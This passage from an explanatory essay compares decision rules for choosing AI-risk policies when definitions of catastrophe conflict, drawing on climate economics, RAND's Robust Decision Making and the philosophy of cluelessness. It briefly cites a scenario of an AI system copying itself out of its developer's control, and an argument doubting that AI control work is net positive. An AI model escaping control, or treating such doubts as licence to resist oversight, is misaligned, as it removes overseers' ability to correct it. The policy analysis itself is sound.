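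Let $k$ again be the value of one curtailed-potential point, measured in extinction points. The long halt ranks first when $k$ is below 0.36, the pause when $k$ is between 0.36 and 1.17, interpretability research when $k$ is between 1.17 and 3, and open release when $k$ is above 3. The pause's lead at $k=1$ is fragile because the threshold of 1.17 is so close. Normalising each column by its range would keep the pause first whatever the value of $k$, but normalising by the gap between the best option and no action would put interpretability research first.

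Very large stakes cause more trouble for minimax regret than for expected choiceworthiness. At the rate of 1.25 million that came from counting lives, the curtailed-potential definition needed a credence of about one in 1.9 million to control the average. Under minimax regret, that definition would control the choice at any credence, as long as it was one of the definitions considered.

Maximin, applied to changes from the baseline, is less sensitive to the exchange rate in this table. Multiplying a column by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss, so interpretability research remains the only option that helps under every definition. If two options did, the choice between them could depend on the exchange rate.

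### Disputed discount rates in climate economics

Economists have applied minimax regret to a similar dispute, over how much today's climate policy should do for people in the distant future. Their models use a *discount rate*, which sets how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. At 1% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $37 today, and at 5% it counts as less than $1.

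The standard formula for the discount rate is $\delta=\rho+\eta g$. The growth of consumption, $g$, is a question of fact, but the other two terms are ethical. $\rho$ measures how much less the welfare of later generations counts, and $\eta$ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Nicholas Stern set $\rho$ at 0.001 and called for rapid cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus set it at 0.03 and favoured slower ones.

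Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, proposed minimax regret as a way to use rival climate models without assigning weights to them. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, extended this approach to the ethical dispute over discount rates. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, to get 42 scenarios. For each scenario, they found the path of emissions cuts that minimised the total cost of cuts and climate damage. They then calculated how much more each of these 42 policies, plus a policy of no cuts, would cost than the best policy in every scenario.

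They repeated the exercise with nine settings for the costs of emissions cuts and climate damage. Each time, a policy designed for a 2% discount rate had the smallest maximum regret. In seven of the nine settings, it kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model was correct. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reports a survey in which the median discount rate chosen by experts was also 2%.

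DeCanio and his co-authors argue that minimax regret might suit people with incompatible values, because it limits how far the policy can fall short by anyone's standard. They compare this to John Rawls's idea of choosing rules for a society without knowing one's own place in it, though Rawls's rule was closer to maximin. They concede that when disagreement is sharp, it may be more realistic to treat policy as a political contest than as a single planner's decision.

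A small largest regret doesn't guarantee consent, since the curtailed-potential delegates would still veto the pause in any negotiation they could walk away from.

The exchange rate matters in the climate study too. Under one middle set of assumptions, making no emissions cuts costs 42% of discounted future world output at a 1% discount rate, against 3.5% under the best policy. At a 5% rate, the figures are 0.79% and 0.51%. Mistakes therefore look much larger at the low rate, which probably explains why the winning policy is near the low end of the range. Someone convinced that 5% is right could object that this counts the other side's losses in the other side's units. The choice of range matters for the same reason. The study's range stops at 1% because its model has no solution at zero.

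### A hundred climate models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, ran a larger test that focused on factual uncertainty. They built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. They then found the best policy for each model and tested it in all 100.

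The minimax-regret policy cut emissions to zero by 2050. Warming under it peaked at 2.2°C on average and 2.6°C in the worst model, while some other policies allowed 5°C. The policy is this strict because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst case. The largest regrets arose in models where warming permanently slows economic growth.

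Rennels and colleagues contrast this with a policy that gave all 100 models equal probability and maximised average welfare. That policy reached zero emissions nearly 30 years later, and they attribute the difference to aversion to regret. But the policy with the smallest *average* regret also reached zero in 2050. Because the best achievable welfare in each model is fixed, that policy must also have the highest average welfare of the 100 policies they compared. It reached zero far earlier than the equal-probability policy, which they optimised separately and did not include in the 100. At least part of the 30-year gap must therefore come from which policies were included, or from how the researchers searched for them.

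### What carries over to AI

An analyst of AI policy could follow climate economists and put facts and values into a single list, pairing each definition of catastrophe with each serious view of how AI development might go. She would also need numbers for every pair. Climate researchers can test their models against temperature records and express most losses as shares of economic output. AI policy has no comparable record of past takeovers or permanent halts, and there is no agreed way to weigh a point of risk under one definition against a point under another.

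The level of detail used to describe each possible truth also matters more for AI. Suppose the analyst describes each one so fully that every option either certainly leads to catastrophe or certainly avoids it. In one possible truth, only the long halt prevents extinction, so every other option has a regret of 100 points. In another, AI would have been safe and the halt becomes permanent stagnation, so the halt has a regret of 100 under the curtailed-potential definition. Every option then has a maximum regret of 100, and the rule can't rank them. To rank them, she must first average over some of the factual uncertainty, as Rennels and colleagues did within each of their models. But averaging requires probabilities, which minimax regret was supposed to avoid.

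In the climate results, minimax regret favoured rapid cuts because most of the large regrets came from doing too little. This doesn't imply that the rule also favours stopping dangerous technology. In the worked table, the largest possible regrets are similar, at 12 for open release and 11 for the long halt, and the rule favours something in between.

### When caution counts against survival

The worst-case rules discussed so far are cautious about which definition is right, but use ordinary averages for what will happen. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers caution about what will happen. He argues that a moderate dislike of risk can give someone who wants the future to contain as much happiness as possible a reason to hasten extinction rather than prevent it.

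In his model, a donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that raises it by the same amount. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | Value | Chance if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | $10^{11}$ | About 99% |
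| Extinction within a century | $10^{4}$ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, a donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years on average.

Pettigrew then applies Buchak's rule for risk-averse choice, raising probabilities to the power 1.5. Someone this cautious would be roughly indifferent between 35 units of a good for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The happy future now gets a weight of $(10^{-5})^{1.5}$, or about $3\times10^{-8}$. The miserable future gets about $1.5\times10^{-7}$, nearly five times as much, although it is far less likely. Reducing the risk of extinction makes both futures more likely, so the cautious donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

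This argument may apply even to donors who don't mind risk, if people who choose for others should give extra weight to those who dislike risk, and most people do dislike it. Pettigrew supports the first condition with the case of a climber leading seven others on one rope. Five of the eight would accept the danger of going on and three would not, and he thinks the leader should turn back.

Pettigrew tests several replies. One is that happy futures might contain art and science with value beyond the pleasure they give, while miserable futures contain no equivalent evil. At his level of caution, this reply changes the answer only if it makes the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, and at a power of 1.6 even a factor of eight isn't enough. Changing the initial chance of extinction, for example from 1% to one in six, makes no difference. It matters more whether the donations also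 improve the futures in which people survive. If they do, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice at a power of 1.5, though someone slightly more cautious may still prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

Another objection is that risk-averse moral choice can override what everyone affected wants. In Pettigrew's example, Ann and Bob both prefer option A, but option B gives a higher total welfare whichever way a coin lands. He answers that anyone who judges outcomes by total welfare would choose B, including people who maximise expected value, so the problem isn't specific to risk aversion.

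He doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. Many readers will take the result as evidence against the theory of value or the form of consequentialism behind it, but he remains agnostic.

The result also depends heavily on the invented chance of a miserable future. If that chance were one in 25 million instead of one in ten million, the same cautious donor would prefer the Happy Future Fund, and nobody can tell those two chances apart. For a donor with no risk aversion, the ranking would reverse only if the miserable future were about as likely as the happy one.

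The reversal also requires an outcome worse than extinction. The Happy Future Fund lowers total risk under all three definitions of catastrophe, because it reduces the chance of extinction far more than it raises the chance of misery. A donor who thinks all catastrophes are equally bad would therefore support it, however cautious she was. A cautious donor would oppose it only if she thought torment was worse than extinction, as the suffering-focused writers do.

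## Looking for options that work under every definition

Averaging, bargaining and minimax regret all need some way to settle conflicts between definitions of catastrophe. A planner might avoid the conflict by finding an intervention that does well whichever definition is right. How hard it is to find one depends on how well it has to do under each definition.

### Three grades of robustness

An *improving* option lowers risk under every definition compared with no action. An *acceptable* option keeps risk within a chosen limit under every definition, even if it does slightly worse than no action under one of them. A *dominant* option beats every rival under every definition. People who call an option "robust" usually mean it is acceptable in this sense.

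The next table applies these tests to the worked example. Each set of limits gives the highest total risk the planner will accept under the extinction, disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions, in that order.

| Option | Improving | Acceptable if the limits are 10%, 19%, 31% | Acceptable if the limits are 11%, 19%, 30% | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | No | No | No | No |
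| Pause with an end date | No | Yes | No | No |
| Open release | No | No | No | No |
| Interpretability research | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The two sets of limits differ by one percentage point in two places, which is enough to change the answer from the pause to interpretability research. So a planner who sets limits can influence the result about as much as one who sets weights. The pause can be acceptable, but it is not improving because it adds one percentage point to the risk of curtailed potential. Interpretability research is improving but fails the first set of limits because it leaves the risk of extinction at 11%.

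Dominant options are rare because one option has to lead in every column. If the columns were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 25 with five options and three definitions, and 1 in 400 with twenty options. The real chance is higher, since the definitions are nested and an intervention that prevents extinction gets some credit under all three. But when there is a dominant option, people can agree on what to do without agreeing on what counts as a catastrophe, so they seldom argue for long. The remaining disputes are mostly over choices where each serious proposal does badly under some definition.

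### Robust Decision Making

RAND, a nonprofit American research institute, developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method of searching for acceptable options. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with the usual practice of predicting the future and then choosing the best response. Analysts use RDM under *deep uncertainty*, when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are.

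The decision-makers begin by listing their goals, the policies they could adopt and the facts they are unsure about. In one 2007 case, RAND helped the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, test its 2005 plan. The plan aimed to meet growing demand by increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and didn't consider climate change.

Analysts next run each policy through a computer model many times, changing the assumptions each time. For the water plan they ran 200 cases, varying the climate, the price of imported water and how well the plan was carried out. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

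The analysts then look for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes. In the water model, three of the six uncertain factors caused the high costs, and only when they occurred together. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected.

Once analysts know why a policy fails, they can repair it and test it again. RAND tried a version of the water plan that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. This cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water at the start, which failed in 25 cases. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed nearly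 all the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

The cycle continues until the decision-makers settle on a plan. In an early application to carbon taxes and technology subsidies, analysts finished by running a search algorithm to look for futures that would overturn their conclusions, and it found none.

The number of failures depends on the spread of assumptions behind the cases, so 25 failures in 200 cases doesn't mean a 12.5% chance of failure. Estimating that chance would require agreed probabilities for those assumptions, and RDM is meant for situations where people don't have them. The conditions that cause failure are more informative than the count, because a planner can watch for them or guard against them.

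Lempert and colleagues give another case in which a hidden assumption determined the result. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States guaranteed insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated renewing the scheme in 2007, its budget office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 factors and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The scheme saved money if Congress covered almost any share of those losses, and Congress renewed it.

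The effects of an AI treaty also depend on what future governments do. Suppose that an analyst looks behind the pause's score of −1 under the curtailed-potential definition and finds ten scenarios, to which the table gave equal weight. In nine, the pause ends on time and lowers the risk by 1 point. In the tenth, governments keep renewing it until it becomes permanent, and the risk rises by 19 points. The average is

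$$\frac{9\times1-19}{10}=-1$$

The pause fails only if it is renewed endlessly. If a rule allowing only one renewal cut the harm in that scenario from 19 points to 4, the average would become 0.5. The analyst would then have to recheck the other columns, because a pause that must end might end while AI was still dangerous. If the limited pause kept even part of the original's gains of 4 and 2 points under the other definitions, it would be an improving option.

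### Keeping the definitions apart

RDM began as a way to deal with disputed facts, but analysts have extended it to disputed goals. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) applies it where people disagree about the nature of the problem as well as the solution, and demonstrates the approach on a simple model of a lake. Lempert and Turner run the analysis separately for each worldview, as Linnerooth-Bayer (2021) explains in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, a commentary on their paper. She thinks this helps because people can stay loyal to the groups whose values they share, which may be necessary for reaching a compromise.

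Another version scores each policy on several measures of success. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* also uses the example of a lake where pollution above an uncertain threshold causes lasting damage. A search program finds policies that represent different trade-offs between the measures, and the analysts retest each policy under other assumptions. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes RDM in general as an analysis with many scenarios and objectives.

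AI policy analysts could treat the risk under each of the three definitions as a separate measure of success with its own limit. They would never add the measures together, so they would not need to weight the definitions against each other. Someone who gives the curtailed-potential definition very little credence could still ask to include it, and its enormous claimed stakes would not outweigh the other two measures. However, an overly strict limit on that measure could block a policy.

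In *Rival framings*, a paper on managing water systems, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) found that a policy designed to minimise expected flood damage may do little to prevent severe floods. Testing several ways of framing the problem lowered the chance of choosing a policy with unintended consequences. Similarly, a treaty designed only to prevent extinction might look excellent until someone measured its effect on the risk of permanent tyranny.

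However, separate measures don't produce a ranking. If no policy meets every limit, the analysis can show what each one gives up, but people must still choose between them. Supporters of this approach see this as a strength because they want analysis to inform debate, not end it. But someone who has to sign or refuse a treaty still needs a way to decide when the trade-offs are clear and the participants disagree.

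RDM can also respond to new facts more easily than to disputes about values. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends preparing for a range of AI futures and choosing observable triggers for changing plans. Its example triggers include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. A government can learn from such events that AI is advancing quickly, but not whether permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction.

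### What exists for AI so far

RAND uses RDM for water, energy and coastal planning. For AI policy, the work so far consists mainly of proposals, strategy papers and role-playing exercises.

A proposal posted online in 2026 would bring *exploratory modelling* to AI governance. Exploratory modellers run a simulation under many assumptions to see what follows from each, rather than trying to predict the future. The proposed software would generate tens of thousands of scenarios by combining events and conditions, such as whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, whether Taiwan's chip factories survive, and whether the American government has stockpiled chips. Policy institutes would adapt the model, look for groups of scenarios in which their proposals failed, and prepare alternatives. The proposal's author had not seen anyone do this for AI governance.

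The author also lists problems. If many institutes used the same model, they might all make the same mistake. AI companies could use the model to predict and outmanoeuvre the institutes. Warning signs might appear only when it was already time to act, because governments and companies keep so much secret.

The model would also be hard to build. The water model could use known relationships between rainfall, groundwater and cost, but nobody has a tested equation for how much a ban on training AI systems raises the chance of permanent tyranny. Lempert and colleagues would answer that a model need only show what follows from a set of assumptions, not make predictions. Even so, the search can't find a failure that depends on something the modellers left out.

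Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the same ideas to the policies in which leading AI companies set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will use. He argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and give little attention to what companies and governments would do if prevention failed, a weakness he calls a "robustness gap". For example, the policies have no clear response to an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself.

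His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each scenario. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

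Mengesha runs no simulations. His main experimental support comes from climate research games in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. In these games, cooperation collapses when players are uncertain where the threshold for disaster lies, even if they understand the stakes and want to cooperate. This is a reason to share plans, though a laboratory game is weak evidence about how rival AI companies and governments would behave.

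*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) also recommends RDM. It points out that governments already work out what they would need in other national emergencies, and could do the same for a broad set of AI scenarios. Paying for everything on the resulting list would be far too expensive, so the paper proposes two criteria for choosing from it: usefulness across many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. These criteria could conflict for an AI takeover, because a safeguard against one might be useless in every other future.

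Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a broader plan for the United States in RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that rival states will race towards AGI because they expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage. Drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many long-term options as possible. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

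The strategy could lower risk under every definition if the main danger is a war between great powers. It may help much less against a gradual loss of control to AI systems, because it does not change the pace of development. The argument for it covers different paths that AGI development might take, but its measure of success is largely American security. Evaluating the strategy under each of the three definitions, with and without a takeover by misaligned AI, would be a good test of how robust it is.

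RAND's role-playing exercises give some evidence that definitions affect what people recommend. In the "Two Moonshots" scenario, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered what the United States should do if China might reach AGI first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured measures to counter China's progress. In another exercise from the same series, about a robot insurgency, participants stressed resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, and a detailed response plan made beforehand (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The exercises record what participants thought under pressure and can't show whether their ideas would have worked.

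### Can good safety measures backfire?

The most likely candidates for improving options are transparency from AI companies, interpretability research and incident reporting. All three give people more information, and it isn't obvious why anyone who fears extinction, disempowerment or stagnation would want less of it. But there are arguments that each could do harm.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the most general argument that safety measures can make a catastrophe worse, in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones. They suggest that AI safety measures may work the same way. If AI is certain to fail at some point, and its failures get worse as it becomes more powerful, then a measure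 that delays the first failure makes it worse. By failure they mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

Much depends on the certainty of failure. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI fails early and causes a loss of $L_1$, while with the measure it has a probability $q$ of never failing and otherwise fails later, at a loss of $L_2$. The measure does harm if

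$$(1-q)L_2>L_1$$

If the later failure would be four times as bad, the measure is worthwhile only if the probability $q$ that it prevents failure for good is above 75%. If failure is certain, $q$ is zero and any delay that makes the failure worse is harmful.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Safety measures depend on people and devices that make mistakes. Near-perfect safety takes very fine control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. And even if safety keeps up with danger on average, a temporary lapse is enough for disaster, and the later the lapse comes, the worse the disaster will be. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't establish that a failure on the scale Cappelen and colleagues have in mind is certain. Their argument also requires safety work to speed up or prolong the growth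 of AI's power before that failure. That could happen if safety work made companies more confident and they built stronger systems sooner, but not if interpretability research persuaded governments to stop them.

An early failure that killed 10,000 people wouldn't count as a catastrophe under any of the three definitions, but a later failure might count under all of them. If the argument is right, interpretability research could therefore raise risk in every column of the worked table. The philosophers concede, though, that if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. For someone who counts only extinction, AI that can already kill everyone has reached that maximum, so delay can't make its failure worse. There is no such maximum for someone who fears a future of permanent torment.

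The philosophers also consider the reply that people learn from failures, which is the purpose of incident reporting. Reports on small accidents draw on failures that have already happened, so they resemble the chalk less than other safety measures do. But if reports of near misses prevent what would have been the first large disaster, they also delay the first one that does happen, and the philosophers could raise the same objection.

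Interpretability research, which explains how AI systems work, might help developers build more capable ones. Cappelen and colleagues cite researcher Dan Hendrycks's warning that safety is often hard to separate from general capabilities. Interpretability could also help a ruler who wanted AI systems to enforce a constitution forever, by making it easier to check that the systems' goals had not changed. That would lower the risk of machines disempowering people while raising the risk of permanent tyranny.

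Transparency can expose information that helps attackers as well as defenders, which is why Mengesha wants tiered access to the most sensitive parts of his registry. He also notes that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, allows for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. News of a rival's carelessness could therefore lead a more careful company to relax its own safeguards. His criticisms of his own registry also apply to incident reporting. Too many false alarms would make people stop trusting the system, and organisations might file plans they could not or did not intend to carry out. Governments might then treat the filed plans as evidence of readiness.

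None of these arguments about what could go wrong comes with a measurement of how often it does, and they don't show that the three measures are harmful on balance. They do make it unsafe to call a measure improving just because nobody has thought of a definition under which it is bad. An option can be robust to disagreements about values and still depend heavily on disputed facts. For example, the score of 1 for interpretability research could be the average of an 80% chance of lowering risk by 2.25 points and a 20% chance of raising it by 4. If the same 20% of cases went wrong under all three definitions, a planner would have a one-in-five chance of doing harm whichever definition was right.

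### Robust but weak

Even if interpretability research is as safe as the worked table assumes, it achieves little in that table. It leaves an extinction risk of 11%, compared with 4% under the long halt, and a curtailed-potential risk of 29%, compared with 25% under open release. Options that nobody objects to may be safe because they change so little. Economists have a similar complaint about maximin, which Cai says often gives advice on climate policy that is too conservative.

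The mix of pause and open release found by bargaining strengthens the objection. It lowers risk by 1.33, 2 and 1 points under the three definitions, matching interpretability research under one and beating it under the other two. A planner who could divide her effort this way would have no reason to choose the research. If she had to choose between pause and open release by lot, the mix would be better than the research only before the draw.

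She may not need to choose between weak and strong options. If the effects add up, combining the pause with interpretability research lowers risk by 5, 3 and 0 points, to totals of 7%, 17% and 30%. Those totals meet both sets of limits in the table of grades, which neither intervention did alone. Weak options of this kind are often more useful for repairing strong ones than for replacing them. The combination works only if there is enough money and attention for both, and if governments don't use the research as an excuse to postpone the pause.

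Another argument for robust options is that the strong ones may never happen. With equal weights, the long halt scores 2.00 and interpretability research scores 1.00. If the research is sure to go ahead and a failed campaign for the halt achieves nothing, a foundation does more good in expectation by funding the research whenever the campaign has less than a 50% chance of success. A 10% chance of a worldwide halt would score only 0.2. This argument favours measures that people with different definitions can support, because they face fewer opponents, but it depends on uncertain estimates of political success.

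Jackson (2026) uses a set of scenarios in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* to argue that modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive lead for a country competing in AI. He focuses on the costs of ordinary AI accidents and on national competitiveness, so his argument doesn't transfer directly to extinction or permanent tyranny. A country that absorbs small accidents well could still be unprepared for a failure it can't recover from.

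## When the weights cannot be pinned down

Averaging and bargaining need an exact weight for each definition of catastrophe, while minimax regret and the search for robust options use none. Many people can give only rough weights. Someone may be sure that the curtailed-potential definition deserves a weight between 10% and 90%, but be unable to say whether it deserves 35% or 45%. The ranking in the worked table changes within that band, so they need a rule that uses the bounds they are sure of without requiring an exact weight.

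### Two rules for a set of weightings

Philosophers say that such a person has *imprecise credences*, and they represent her opinion by a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Here each member of the set is a weighting of the three definitions. Suppose she allows the weight on curtailed potential, $p$, to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 and splits the rest equally between the other two. The long halt's expected value then falls from 3.6 at $p = 0.2$ to −1.2 at $p = 0.6$. She has no view about which weights in the range are better, so she doesn't regard the midpoint, 0.4, as the most likely.

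Let $R$ be her set of weightings and $EC_w(A)$ the expected choiceworthiness of option $A$ under weighting $w$. *Maximality* drops $A$ only if there is a single rival $B$ such that

$$EC_w(B)>EC_w(A)\quad\text{for every } w \text{ in } R$$

*E-admissibility* keeps $A$ only if there is at least one weighting $w$ in $R$ such that

$$EC_w(A)\ge EC_w(B)\quad\text{for every rival } B$$

| Option | Score at $p=0.2$ | Score at $p=0.6$ | Best under some weighting | Maximality | E-admissibility |
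|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | 3.6 | −1.2 | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| Pause with an end date | 2.2 | 0.6 | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| Open release | 0.2 | 2.6 | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| Interpretability research | 1.0 | 1.0 | No | Permitted | Dropped |
| No action | 0.0 | 0.0 | No | Dropped | Dropped |

Maximality rules out only one option, doing nothing, because interpretability research beats it at every weight. E-admissibility also rules out interpretability research because it is never the best option. The pause beats it whenever $p$ is below 0.5, and open release beats it whenever $p$ is above a third.

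Both rules leave her with three very different policies and no preference among them, but she has not judged them equally good. The long halt is 3.4 points ahead of open release at one end of her range and 3.8 points behind at the other. If she had judged the two exactly equal, improving open release by half a point under every definition would make her prefer it. Instead, the halt would still be 2.9 points ahead at one end and 4.3 behind at the other, and she would still have no preference. Philosophers call such options *incomparable*.

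Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, calls the E-admissible test "the liberal rule" and sees why people might favour it. Maximality can permit an option that no weighting in the set recommends, as it does with interpretability research, and he considers this maximality's chief fault. He still thinks maximality may be the better rule on balance, because it lets a person prefer one option to another only if all her weightings agree.

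The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against such options in an essay for *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a competition on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Under standard assumptions, if an option is best under no weighting, some lottery over the other options beats it under every weighting. A fair coin toss between the pause and open release beats interpretability research under every weighting, so maximality would rule out the research too if the government could choose by tossing a coin.

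One of the competition's judges replied that once the coin lands, the government will have either the pause or open release, and neither beats interpretability research at every weight. The government would have preferred the lottery to the research, but would not prefer whichever intervention the lottery gave it to the research. The dispute disappears if the government can fund the research alongside another intervention and the effects add up, because both rules then keep the same three options, each with research added.

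A more practical difficulty is deciding where the range should end. If she narrowed it to 0.41–0.6, both rules would permit only open release. If she then admitted one more weighting, with $p$ at 0.38, the pause would be permissible again. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* (2026) objects that people with imprecise credences may also be unable to say what their range is, and suggests that in that case one might as well stop modelling beliefs with probabilities. Mogensen mentions a possible repair, in which weightings belong to the set to varying degrees.

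Magnus Vinding proposed in the same competition that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. A result above 1 means the ranges don't overlap. The pause scores 1.75 against doing nothing, which is a firm preference, and only 0.06 against the long halt. This avoids the sudden jump from a definite ranking to none. But it treats the midpoint as special. In the worked table, every option reaches its midpoint at a weight of exactly 0.4, so comparing midpoints brings back the precise weight she said she didn't have.

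### Cluelessness about consequences

The same problem arises for facts as well as values, and on a larger scale. A priest in Passau, Germany, reported that Johann Kühberger, his predecessor at the cathedral, had as a boy saved Adolf Hitler, then also a child, from drowning in the Danube. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that if actions are right or wrong because of all their consequences, we almost never know whether an action is right, since most of its consequences lie in a future we can't foresee.

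For many choices, we seem to need only the expected value of the consequences, not knowledge of the consequences themselves. We have no more reason to think that helping one stranger across the road will lead to a tyranny than that helping another will, so those possibilities cancel out. Greaves argued in 2016 that other choices are harder because there are real reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Her example is giving people bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may make the future population larger or smaller, and a larger population may be good or bad. Private funding for the nets may also affect local politics in ways that are hard to trace. She suggested that a reasonable person might respond to such evidence with imprecise credences.

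Mogensen combines this with maximality. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which at the time could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience. If the indirect effects of these donations matter far more than the direct ones, maximality permits either donation, even for someone who cares only about doing the most good, for everyone and at all times. This is because some of her reasonable probability functions will favour the malaria charity and others won't.

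Mogensen offers this as a challenge and doesn't claim that nobody can meet it. He concludes that we lack a convincing decision theory that gives serious weight to the long-term future, accounts for our uncertainty about it, and still supports the usual rankings of charitable causes. Anyone can avoid the problem by giving up one of these three requirements, for example by caring mainly about people now alive. Supporters of maxipok would find that hard to accept, because Bostrom's argument for the rule depends on the number of people who could live in the future.

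### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni gave a more radical argument in a 2025 series of essays. Greaves and Mogensen were concerned with evidence that is hard to weigh, whereas DiGiovanni starts from *unawareness*, which means that many possible outcomes have never occurred to us and that we understand the rest only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for instance, covers an enormous number of possible worlds, some far better than others.

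- *Normative*: an impartial concern for everyone's welfare justifies choosing A over B only if we expect, at least roughly, that an idealised version of ourselves who could add up all the consequences would give A the higher expected value.
- *Conceptual*: if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or the same. Any exact number would be arbitrary, and an informal best guess can be just as arbitrary.
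- *Empirical*: for any two actions that people really choose between, our understanding of the total consequences is that coarse.

It follows that an impartial concern for welfare never justifies preferring one action to another. DiGiovanni thinks honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people, because they don't depend on estimating the fate of the universe.

His case study is AI control, the methods meant to keep untrustworthy AI systems from doing harm. In one version, a control project makes it 2 percentage points less likely that a rogue AI will permanently determine the future and 1 point more likely that benevolent humans will. On his scale, the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7. The project is worth +0.0058 if the benevolent humans' future is worth 2, but −0.0122 if that future is worth 0.2. He regards both 2 and 0.2 as reasonable guesses, since humans might turn out to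 be stubborn or uncooperative once in charge.

In another pair of cases, the sign of the project's value depends on whether it makes a rogue AI less likely at all. It might make AI companies complacent, or speed up the development of more powerful systems. An intervention is therefore good only if it prevents the outcome it targets and that outcome is worse than whatever replaces it. DiGiovanni thinks unawareness undermines both judgements.

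The worked table does not show this problem because its entries are exact. Suppose that, besides the doubt about weights, each intervention's score could be up to 1.5 points too high or too low, independently of the others. Every intervention could then be worse than doing nothing. Maximality would permit all five options. E-admissibility would too, because at a weight of 0.4 no intervention scores above 1.4, so doing nothing could turn out best.

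Much of DiGiovanni's evidence for the empirical premise comes from history. People have often discovered considerations that reversed their view of an intervention. Early warnings about artificial general intelligence seemed clearly good, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. Someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. If this has kept happening, we are probably missing equally important considerations now.

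### Does the argument prove too much?

Michael Dickens, another entrant in the 2026 competition, objects that unawareness affects everyday decisions too. A person who eats a sandwich can't list all the ways it might kill her. If coarse understanding makes the choice between AI policies arbitrary, it should also make the choice of what to eat for lunch arbitrary. Since that choice isn't arbitrary, the argument must be flawed.

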